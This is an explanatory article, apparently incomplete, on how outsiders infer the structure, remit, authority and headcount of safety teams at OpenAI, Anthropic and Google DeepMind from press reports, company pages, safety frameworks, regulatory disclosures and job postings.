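# Reconstructing the structure of AI lab safety teams from public evidence

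## What outsiders try to map and why it is hard to see

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's AI models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this in a statement on 18 August, which now appears at the top of TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), one of the articles that had repeated the newspaper's story.

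OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has safety teams, named units whose stated job is to reduce harm from the company's own AI systems. None of the three publishes an organization chart, so outsiders work out which teams exist and how they fit together from public evidence such as job postings, the author lists of research papers, staff members' posts and profiles, and press reports. The resulting map is usually incomplete and partly out of date.

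### Five kinds of claim

Saying that a lab "has a safety team" can mean several things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

The simplest claim is that a unit exists, meaning that the company uses a name for it and some people would say they belong to it. OpenAI's denial in August was a claim of this kind.

A unit's remit is the work that the company has assigned to it. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, took the duties of OpenAI's new head of preparedness from the company's own job listing. They include ensuring that OpenAI develops and deploys AI systems safely and prepares for the risks they pose. A remit that broad overlaps with that of almost any other safety team, so it gives little idea of where one team's work ends and another's begins.

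The reporting line is the chain of managers from a team up to the chief executive. It matters because safety and product staff sometimes disagree about a release, and the first manager above both is the natural person to settle it. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president role in July 2026. If that is right, the vice president could settle a dispute between a safety researcher and a model developer that might have gone to the chief executive under separate reporting lines.

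Outsiders also try to work out who belongs to a unit and how many members it has. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* gave a figure of seven for a team that OpenAI had set up in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission. That figure is easy to interpret because it covers one unit. Anyone counting across several units has to state which kinds of work they include and how they count people who split their time. One option is to use full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

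The hardest claims to support are about a team's resources and authority, meaning how much computing power it can use for its experiments and whether it has a say over releases. Outsiders can sometimes see that someone used such authority without learning who. For example, TNW noted that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August 2026, after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company calls critical, and that OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

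### Formal and working structure

Each of the five claims can be about the formal structure (the named units and who reports to whom) or the working structure (who actually works with whom), and the two can differ widely.

Suppose a company has an Evaluations team of five people whose manager, Ana, reports to the head of safety. Before each release, the company needs to test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two of the five are on loan to the product group, where they write filters. The other three build the tests with three engineers who report to the head of research, and all six meet with Ana every morning. The formal structure has five people on the Evaluations team and puts testing under safety, but in the working structure six people do the testing. Three of them depend on a manager outside safety for their pay and promotion.

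If the company dissolves the Evaluations team and moves its staff into research, the six testers may still meet every morning. A newspaper report that the team was gone and a spokesperson's statement that the work continued would then both be correct. Conversely, if the head of research calls the three engineers back to other duties, the company loses half of its testers without any change to its organization chart.

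Arrangements like Ana's are common in business. Grainger (2026), in *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles*, describes companies that split a project into the skills it needs and then bring in people from across the business, often using an internal database of who can do what. Her examples do not come from frontier labs, so they show only that a gap between the org chart and the daily work would not be unusual there.

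### Who uses such maps

An applicant with a job offer wants to know who she would work for, what she would work on, and how long that arrangement is likely to last. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. TNW reported that by mid-August he had moved to a narrower role, studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Someone who joined in the spring to work under him on biological risk could have had a new manager by the end of the summer.

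Journalists need a map to judge whether a departure or a merger of teams is news, and some draw their own. The technology publication The Information runs a series of organization charts, and Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, mentions charting Anthropic's leadership when the company had about 300 employees.

Policymakers need to know whom to hold answerable. TNW argued that when a named team is responsible for judging whether a model is too dangerous, regulators, reporters and the company's own staff can point to that team afterwards. The same article also argued that warnings can pile up unread in a central team, and that analysts who work beside the engineers may get more done. Which side is right at a given lab depends mostly on the team's authority, so knowing only that a team exists does little to help a policymaker decide whom to hold answerable.

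Researchers who estimate the size of the AI safety field need headcounts and a rule for whom to include. Others use similar evidence to study strategy. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, searched the labs' careers pages for signs of their product plans and how they obtain computing power and data.

### The kinds of safety work

The word "safety" covers several jobs that have little to do with one another from day to day. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out how it arrives at an answer, whereas most other methods judge the model by its answer alone. Dangerous-capability testers measure what harm a model could do or help someone do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), the subjects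 of such testing at OpenAI included persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and a model's ability to copy or adapt itself without human help.

Product safeguards are the filters, monitoring systems and account bans that keep customers from doing harm with a model on sale. Policy staff deal with governments and help write the company's own rules. These include its safety framework, which is the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

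Labs divide safety work differently, and one lab's division may change from year to year. In December 2023, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, OpenAI's Safety Systems team dealt with misuse of existing models and products, while its Superalignment team worked on safety for future models far more capable than people. In its August 2026 statement, the company described a division by subject, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. The Preparedness team, as Infobae and TNW describe it, had worked across these categories. Its staff tested models, designed ways to contain the risks they found, and helped write policy on testing and monitoring.

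Comparing "the safety team" at two labs may mean comparing interpretability researchers at one with fraud investigators at the other. It is safer to start with a kind of work and find out who does it at each company.

### Why the structure is hard to see

Without a published organization chart, outsiders learn even basic facts incidentally. OpenAI first named the executive responsible for its work on dangerous capabilities when it was rebutting a news story. It told TNW that the leaders of that work all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

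Job titles help little here, though they would fill many of the gaps at an ordinary company. OpenAI and Anthropic give both researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff". Two Stanford researchers found that in December 2025 about 39% of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn and 31% of OpenAI's listed it as their current title, according to Sky News Arabia's *مسمى وظيفي "غامض" ينتشر في شركات الـ AI.. فماذا يعني؟*. Dunham (2026) points out in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?* that employers then have to work out how to signal rank.

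Ranks and specialities still exist under the shared job title. In the Japanese trade article *なぜAI企業は社内で「ソフトウェアエンジニア」と呼ばなくなったのか*, 一色 observes that Anthropic advertises for a "Research Engineer, Interpretability" but lists its employees in official profiles simply as members of technical staff. An outsider can therefore see the speciality while the job is open, but may lose sight of it once the job is filled.

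Secrecy is one explanation for the shared title, since a rival recruiter learns far more from "Senior Staff Research Engineer, Pretraining" than from "member of technical staff". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different original reason. 一色 cites him as saying that he borrowed the title from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto because he did not want to sort people into researchers and engineers. An uninformative title is therefore not evidence that a particular person does secret work.

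Confidentiality rules keep staff from filling in what the titles leave out. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had played no part, while the three warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking openly about risks. Either way, colleagues now have a reason to be more careful about explaining in public who works on what.

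The labs are also growing so fast that accurate descriptions soon go out of date. Anthropic went from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, a figure that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes from the company's share-offering filing. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports the same growth, more than fivefold, from an amended version of the filing. Even if nobody left in between, more than four in five of the people at Anthropic in September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months and would not appear on a perfect map of the company from December 2024.

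### Three tests for a source

Since no single kind of evidence settles the matter, the same three questions apply to every source in the sections that follow.

Sources differ in what they are in a position to know. A team member knows who comes to the morning meeting but may not know what the board discussed. A spokesperson can look up any reporting line but speaks for the company. Former employees know how things stood until they left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. The figure came from one person, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there on governance. He had been close enough to make a reasonable count, but the company had not published the records that could confirm it.

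The test also requires tracing a story to its original source. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and the articles in Infobae and TNW all relayed the Financial Times report, so they add no sources beyond the newspaper's own. Similarly, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson in the same words as TNW, which is good evidence of what OpenAI said but does not further support the denial itself.

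A claim's as-of date is the date for which it holds, which is often earlier than the date on the page. Platformer wrote that OpenAI had broken up the mission alignment team "in recent weeks", so the seven-person team no longer existed when readers learned its size. Pages also change after publication. ETV Bharat published its story on 17 August and added OpenAI's denial the next day, so a copy saved before the update would not include the denial.

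Job titles need the same care. Kommersant's later report on David Robinson's departure from OpenAI called him the head of the safety department, although OpenAI had described Jain as head of safety in August. Robinson may have taken over the post in the meantime, or the newspaper may have used the title imprecisely.

**What would the source look like if the claim were false?** If it would look much the same, it is weak evidence, however sincere. Probability theory gives the rule an exact form:

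odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab's safety team can hold back a release. She then finds a company blog post about how central safety is to everything the company does. The probability of such a post might be 95% if the team has this power and 90% if it doesn't. Because these are nearly equal, her confidence rises only to about 51%. If she had instead found a system card (the report a company publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards) in which the company named the team that had delayed the launch and explained why, her confidence would have risen much more. Few companies would publish that even if the team had this power, perhaps 20%, but hardly any would if it didn't, perhaps 2%. Her confidence would then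 be about 91%. The percentages are invented, and the method does not require exact ones.

Some evidence supports putting the figure for the blog post as high as 90%. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was advertising for staff to "shape and execute how our technical safety work is externally communicated". The listing asked for candour about remaining uncertainties, and good communicators can make sound work easier to understand, but they can also produce a polished account of a team that has little influence.

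The same test gives different results for the two parts of OpenAI's August statement. The company could have said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" whether the team still met every day or little more than its name survived, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the working structure. The part about Jain is more useful because, if it had been false, the people who supposedly reported to her would have known at once, and any of them could have told a reporter.

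## What the companies publish about their own safety teams

OpenAI named its head of safety in August 2026 to rebut a newspaper story. Companies also publish much about their safety teams without such pressure, on research blogs and corporate web pages and in safety frameworks and system cards. California and the European Union now require companies to disclose some of this information. The people who write these documents can look up who reports to whom, so they should rarely get a team's name or leader wrong. Omissions and outdated pages are bigger risks for an outsider.

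### Google DeepMind's team posts

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described their group as the company's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They called it the AGI Safety & Alignment team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.)

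The team had two parts, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment had subteams for subjects such as interpretability and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check). Frontier Safety worked on the company's safety framework and ran tests for dangerous capabilities. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, as "executive sponsor". The team belonged to a wider AI Safety and Alignment organization under Dragan, which also included Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment. Gemini Safety did safety training for the current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment worked on techniques for accommodating different values and viewpoints.

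An outsider could draw two levels of an organization chart from that one paragraph. It is strong evidence that the units existed and good evidence of their remits, because colleagues who read the post would have noticed a false entry. It shows the reporting line only up to Dragan. Legg is named as a sponsor, but a sponsor usually backs a team without managing it, so Dragan's own manager remains unclear. The post also doesn't specify which of the four leaders ran which part.

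They also wrote that the team had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far in 2024. Growth compounds, so the two figures have to be multiplied:

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

By the time of the post, the team was about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023. (Adding the percentages gives 76%, which is too low.) The post gives no starting headcount, so this growth can't be converted into a number of people. A team of 10 would have grown to 19, and a team of 40 to 76. The post also does not specify whether the growth includes people who moved from other teams, which would enlarge this team without adding anyone to safety work at the company.

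Shah and colleagues posted the text on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, on 20 August 2024. The team's newer blog on Substack has nearly the same text under a title ending in "October 2024", with the same 37% growth "so far this year". August is the safer date for the growth figure and the list of leaders, because the unchanged percentage suggests that nobody recounted, and the team later referred to its "last major update in August 2024".

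The next major update came almost two years later, in two posts that together show how much had changed. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes the team's research (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), and *We're hiring! (July 2026)* describes the team to applicants (Farquhar and Shah, 2026).

| | August 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Dragan, Shah, Dafoe and Orr, with Legg as sponsor | Shah leads the team; Neel Nanda leads interpretability |
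| Frontier Safety | One of the team's two parts | Many teams across Google share the work |
| New areas | – | Deep alignment and stress testing |
| Main interpretability method | Sparse autoencoders | Several methods, chosen by practical results |
| Wider organization | Three units under Dragan | No description |
| Growth | 39%, then 37% | No figure |

The change to Frontier Safety matters most for measuring the company's effort. In 2024 the AGI Safety & Alignment team did much of this work itself. By 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote, the work had spread across "a huge number of teams across Google". A 2026 count of the team would therefore miss many people doing work that its members did in 2024. The team's headcount could have fallen while the company put more people on the work.

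A team's work can also change while its name stays the same. The interpretability researchers had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that a person can understand. They got mostly negative results when they tried to use it for other tasks, and moved most of their effort elsewhere. An applicant who knew only the 2024 post would have prepared for work that was no longer the team's focus.

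Shah and Farquhar explained that the deep alignment team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Now the team chooses projects that should carry over to later systems, and works closely with the Gemini teams to get the results into the models on sale. But in the hiring post they wrote the same month, they told applicants that they expected much of the work on current systems not to carry over to the systems that pose significant risks. Both descriptions may be fair for a team with several research programmes, but an outsider who read only one post would get a lopsided idea of the team's remit.

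Neither 2026 post mentions Dragan, Dafoe, Orr, Legg or Voices of All in Alignment. This is weak evidence of a change, since posts about one team's research and vacancies would probably omit them anyway. Other pages can sometimes supply a later date, as when Google DeepMind (2025) described Legg in April 2025 as the leader of its AGI Safety Council.

The posts are less useful as evidence of a team's resources and authority. Farquhar and Shah told applicants that the team had "significant leadership support" and substantial computing power. Almost any team that was hiring would write that, whether or not it could get the computing power it asked for.

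### "About" pages

Corporate pages about safety are usually vaguer because companies write them for the general public. On its *Responsibility & Safety* page, Google DeepMind says its "interdisciplinary teams" are committed to understanding AI's opportunities and risks. This confirms that people at the company work on the subject, but a reader can't match the phrase to a particular unit.

Documents for governments can be more specific. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described its safety work as divided among several teams. The preparedness team identified, forecast and measured potential catastrophic risks. Safety and alignment research teams worked to make models reliable and get them to follow human intent. Platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored customers' use of the models, acted against violations and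 passed what they learned back to the "upstream safety teams". This is good evidence of what each team was responsible for at the time, and the last detail is limited evidence of how the teams worked together. The update does not show how many people did each job or whether the upstream teams acted on what they were told.

Companies can edit web pages without notice. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such edits, recorded versions of OpenAI's safety page on 2 June and 19 August 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI rearranged the page and replaced some of the documents featured on it, including its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company may have wanted newer documents on the page. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But a reader could easily have taken the change as a sign that the company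 was abandoning the policy, because the dispute over the Preparedness team was in the news the week of 19 August.

### Who decides, according to a safety framework

Safety frameworks are the best published source on formal authority. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of 15 April 2025, sets out how the company decides whether to release a model that might be dangerous:

1. Before release, staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
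2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached a dangerous level of capability, or it can ask for deeper tests.
3. If the model has reached such a level, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group judges whether these are sufficient and makes a recommendation.
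4. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require more information. The board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group therefore advises, the chief executive decides and the board can overrule him. The appendix on decision-making shows that the group depends on the executives it advises, who appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also make a decision without the group taking part, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

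The group does make the final decision on some smaller questions. It decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear, and it approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a given capability could lead to severe harm. Both powers affect which models get close scrutiny.

All of this is strong evidence about the formal structure. OpenAI committed itself in public, and it allows employees to request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Staff could therefore notice if the company ignored the procedure. Outsiders cannot learn from the framework how often the chief executive follows the advice, or who sits on the group. For example, under the framework, the chief executive or his designate was supposed to make the decision to slow work on the next model in August 2026, but the framework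 does not show who actually made it.

Google DeepMind's equivalent of OpenAI's advisory group is its Launch Review forum. According to Google (2026), the forum "approves model releases", whereas OpenAI's group can only recommend them. The wording suggests that the forum has more formal authority. To find out whether it also has more influence, one would need to know who sits on it and whether it has ever refused a release that senior executives wanted.

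### System cards and incident reports

The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its tests for each major release, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though OpenAI may redact or summarize them. A system card that contains this information is good evidence that someone at the company did the work it describes before that launch. Because the card is dated, it is also useful for checking whether work continued after a reported reorganization. The framework does not commit OpenAI to naming the team that did the work.

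A team's post sometimes explains which teams did which work. Shah and Farquhar used Google DeepMind's risk report on its Gemini 3 Pro model as an example of how the company divides such work. Their team, AGI Safety & Alignment, had developed the tests the company used to assess the model's instrumental reasoning, meaning its ability to work out the steps towards a goal. For harmful manipulation and cyberattacks, the report drew on evaluation research by partner teams, so it would be wrong to credit the whole report to AGI Safety & Alignment.

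Incident reports could show more about authority, since a full account of an emergency would include who stopped what and when. The procedure in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, would allow the company to disclose much less. Staff may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a customer, a regulator or the press. They judge how severe it is, and "response teams" contain it and look for the cause. The company then determines whether it is legally required to tell the authorities and whether it should inform anyone else. The public might hear nothing, or might get a report that attributes every action to "OpenAI", which would show that the company had responded but not which unit has the power to shut a model down.

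### What the law adds

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites and put it into practice. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must cover internal governance controls and the company's methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Brookings also lists internal governance systems among the law's requirements.

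These duties leave companies a lot of discretion. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only had to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, which the analysis described as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On that reading, a company could probably comply by describing a decision procedure without naming a team or manager.

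Some information also goes to officials instead of the company's website. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. According to ZwillGen, they may redact the documents they do publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. A company can follow it or show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter promise to create, implement and update a framework for managing systemic risks, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

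That framework should cover internal responsibility. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, published a template for companies that want to follow the Code. Its "Risk responsibility" section begins with the definition of responsibilities. The public may see little of the supporting detail, though. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk, explains that companies have to give their model reports, which are roughly equivalent to system cards, to the EU's AI Office.

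OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with the California law and the EU Code, so the document is a fair test of what those rules lead companies to disclose. Its section on responsibility for risk management assigns compliance with the California law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and with the EU Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For details of who decides on releases, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which was already public. A regulator can use this section to identify the legal entity responsible for a breach, but it doesn't tell job applicants which team they would join.

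The document's section on amendments lists the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and the Chief Information Security Officer among those who may propose changes. OpenAI therefore still used those titles on 28 May 2026, although it did not name the people who held them. The list may have soon become outdated, since the Head of Preparedness had reportedly changed roles by mid-August.

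### Old pages outlive the teams they describe

In May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee on its website. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had dismantled the company's existing safety team weeks earlier. OpenAI's announcement named five of the company's own experts as members. They were the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the head of security, Matt Knight, and the heads of Alignment Science (John Schulman), Preparedness (Aleksander Madry) and Safety Systems (Lilian Weng).

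Within a year the list was mostly out of date. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar roles at OpenAI. In September 2024 OpenAI had also turned the committee into an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and Altman had left it. OpenAI announced this on a new page and did not update the May 2024 announcement, which was still online in August 2026 and listed Madry, Weng and Schulman under their old titles.

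Everything on that page was true when OpenAI published it, and a company has good reason not to rewrite its dated announcements. But someone who finds the page two years later would be wrong to copy its titles into a chart of the present company.

Links to old documents can spread the same error. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed Superalignment among the teams that the Preparedness team would coordinate with. OpenAI dismantled Superalignment in May 2024. OpenAI's update for the Paris summit nine months later still linked to the 2023 framework, so an official who followed the link would have read about a team that no longer existed.

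Companies have much more reason to announce a new team than a closure. A new team attracts applicants and reassures customers and governments, while a closure mostly attracts press coverage. The public learned from Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team. Some teams also change gradually, with no single event to announce. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety work grew until many teams shared it, and it would be hard to say exactly when the 2024 description stopped being true.

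Taken together, company pages therefore tend to show too many teams. An outsider can correct for this by looking for two dates for each team: the last time the company described it in the present tense, and the first time after that when the company should have mentioned it but did not. For Voices of All in Alignment, the first date is August 2024, based on the team posts. July 2026 is a poor candidate for the second, because Shah and Farquhar were describing only their own team. A full list of Google DeepMind's safety units without that name would be much better evidence that the unit had closed, although the company might also have renamed it.

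## What job postings show

A job ad has to be roughly accurate to be useful to the company, because applicants use it to decide whether to apply, and the person hired soon finds out whether it was true. Companies also tend to remove ads once they have hired someone, so a careers page has fewer outdated entries than a page of old announcements. There are also many ads to study. OpenAI listed 817 open jobs on 21 September 2026.

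### One posting, line by line

OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* was online on 3 September 2026 and still on the company's job list on 21 September. The line under the title reads "Safety Systems - San Francisco", which is good evidence that OpenAI still used the name Safety Systems in September and listed the job under it. The reported merger of safety and research in July had therefore not removed the name, at least from the careers site. The location applies only to this job, and colleagues may work elsewhere.

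The "About the Team" text gives the team's name, Agent Safety, and its remit, which is to keep AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from causing severe unintended harm. The team trains agents to make better decisions, measures whether this works, and builds oversight systems that catch harmful actions. This text is as good evidence of the team's remit as a corporate page, and more recent than most. It does not show how many people do the work, or whether anyone does yet. OpenAI wrote in its ad for *Researcher, Misalignment Research* that "we are building a misalignment research team" and listed four areas of work for it. A chart based on team names in ads would include that team, though it may have had no members at the time.

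Neither the Agent Safety team's manager nor the department head appears in the ad. A reader learns which department the team reports to but has to find the rest of the reporting line elsewhere.

According to the listed duties, the new researcher will study past incidents, build tests from them, and work closely with "post-training, capabilities, oversight, and pre-training partners". Most of these partners are outside safety, in the groups that make the models. The mention of oversight is puzzling because it is also one of the team's own three areas. OpenAI may have a separate oversight group, or the Agent Safety team may have split the work internally. The September list fits either explanation, since it has one oversight job with "Agent Safety" in the title and another without.

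Applicants don't need previous experience in safety or alignment, so a count of safety staff based on their backgrounds would miss some of the people this team hires.

The Agent Safety job pays $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity. In August OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a related job, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, and wanted candidates with at least two years in AI safety and four in research engineering. The Agent Safety job has no such minimum, so seniority doesn't obviously explain its higher pay. OpenAI may have found these people harder to hire or needed them more urgently. Pay is evidence of what the company will spend on one person, but it is little evidence of the team's budget or its influence over releases.

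### Putting several ads together

A second copy of an ad sometimes has a detail that the first lacks. OpenAI's own site listed *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* under Alignment, but a copy on an investor's job board, dated 12 May 2026, gives the department as Research. Ashby, the recruitment software behind OpenAI's job list, has separate fields for department and team, so Alignment was probably a team within Research. A copy of OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026), posted a week later, gives the department as Safety Systems. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept its alignment researchers and its preparedness staff in different departments in May 2026.

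These labels reflect the formal structure, which may not match who works together. OpenAI filed *Data Scientist, Preparedness* under Data Science, but the ad places the Preparedness team in Safety Systems. The data scientist would presumably work with one group and have a manager in another. The September list also has two interpretability jobs, one under Alignment and one under Safety Systems, so an applicant interested in interpretability may want to ask about both.

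Google DeepMind sometimes states in a job ad that one team is part of another. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind*, an undated ad, is for a team "within the AGI Safety and Alignment Team". In a July ad, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), the company listed the subjects it most wanted to hire for: deep alignment, stress testing, interpretability, agent control and amplified oversight. The list shows where the team meant to grow, but it may not cover every subteam, since one that wasn't hiring would be missing.

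Several ads for the same team are often one source, because they share copied text. OpenAI's ads for Frontier Risk Mitigations and *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* described Preparedness in much the same three parts, so OpenAI very likely copied the text from one to the other. Copied text can also stay in an ad after the team has changed. The Frontier Risk Mitigations ad still described a working Preparedness team in August 2026, the month of the disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded it. But the ad would have read the same if OpenAI had disbanded the team and not updated it.

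Work can also appear to move between teams. By 21 September, OpenAI no longer listed the Alignment Oversight job, and the Agent Safety team was advertising similar work under Safety Systems. OpenAI may have transferred the work to Agent Safety, or it may equally have filled the first job and started a second effort. To tell which, an outsider would need to find out where a member of the Alignment Oversight team works now.

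### When an ad appeared and when it went

The usual tool for dating an ad is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, which lets anyone search the saved copies of a given address. The procedure is simple:

1. Look up all saved copies of the ad's address. Each has a timestamp running from the year down to the second, and Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, explains how to thin out a long list to, say, one copy per hour.
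2. Open the earliest copy that contains the ad. Its date is the first-seen date, and the company posted the ad on that day or earlier.
3. Open the latest copy that contains the ad. This gives the last-seen date.
4. Open the next copy after that. If the ad is gone, the company removed it somewhere between the two.

Step 4 requires reading the page, because an address can still work after the ad is gone. By 21 September 2026, the address of the Security Preparedness Lead ad opened OpenAI's complete list of 817 jobs, which did not include that job. A program that checked only whether the address still worked would have recorded the job as open. Someone who read the page would conclude that OpenAI had removed the ad between 19 May, the posting date on the investor's board, and 21 September. Copies saved in the summer would narrow that four-month range.

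The posting dates on job boards need checking as well. One board dates the American version of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment ad to 22 July 2026, and another dates what appears to be the same ad to 14 August. The later date may just be when that board copied the ad. Ashby records a publication time for each job, which is better evidence if someone saved the data while the ad was open.

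A company can also change its recruitment software. An earlier analysis of the labs' vacancies took Google DeepMind's jobs from a board run by the software company Greenhouse, but the July 2026 ad refers to applicants' Google Careers profiles. If Google DeepMind has moved its ads, anyone still counting jobs on the old board would mistake the move for a collapse in hiring.

### What a count of openings can show

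In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the open jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. They found that "go-to-market" jobs, meaning sales and the work that supports it, had grown over a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical staff who help customers put AI to use. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

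These figures don't show whether the labs were losing interest in research, or in safety research in particular. Denain and Hutcheson gave no research share for the year before, and their research category covers much more than safety. A share can also fall while the number of jobs rises. They reported that OpenAI's 21 jobs in chip development were 3% of its openings, which implies about 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. If OpenAI had advertised 40 research jobs out of 400 a year earlier (invented figures), the research share would have fallen from 10% to 7% while the number of research jobs rose by a quarter.

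Denain and Hutcheson warned that postings show the roles a company wants to fill, not its current staff. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One listing might lead to ten hires, one or none. The recruitment software Greenhouse allows for this by giving a job ad and the job behind it separate identification numbers. Ads for "prospects", which collect names for later, have no job number.

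They also found that Google DeepMind's ads showed little about sales, because Google's existing sales organization sells Gemini. The ads probably show little about safety too. Much of DeepMind's Frontier Safety work had spread to other teams across Google by July 2026, and Google may advertise those jobs without the words "DeepMind" or "safety".

Some evidence suggests that the method works when used with care. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) applied it to six Chinese companies and compared part of the result with published accounts. Z.ai's go-to-market ads were mostly for selling to businesses, and it earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own equipment. MiniMax advertised mostly for marketing staff, and about 70% of its revenue came from consumer products. Wu and colleagues left ByteDance's and Alibaba's AI teams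 out of that comparison because the parent companies may handle their sales. Nobody has comparable accounts for safety staff at the Western labs, so a count of safety ads is harder to check.

### Openings are not staff

Two imaginary labs show how far apart the two shares can be.

| | Staff | Safety staff | Open jobs | Open safety jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
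| Lab B | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |

Lab B has a fifth as many safety staff as Lab A, though the labs' careers pages make Lab B look five times as committed to safety. If both labs fill every advertised job and nobody leaves, 104 of Lab A's 1,200 staff (8.7%) and 40 of Lab B's 1,200 (3.3%) will work on safety.

On the same assumptions, safety's share of the staff falls whenever its share of the openings is smaller than its present share of the staff, as at Lab A. The openings therefore show the direction of change only to someone who already knows the present share, which is usually what an outsider is trying to find out.

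The time it takes to fill a job also distorts the picture:

ads open at any moment = hires per month × months each ad stays up

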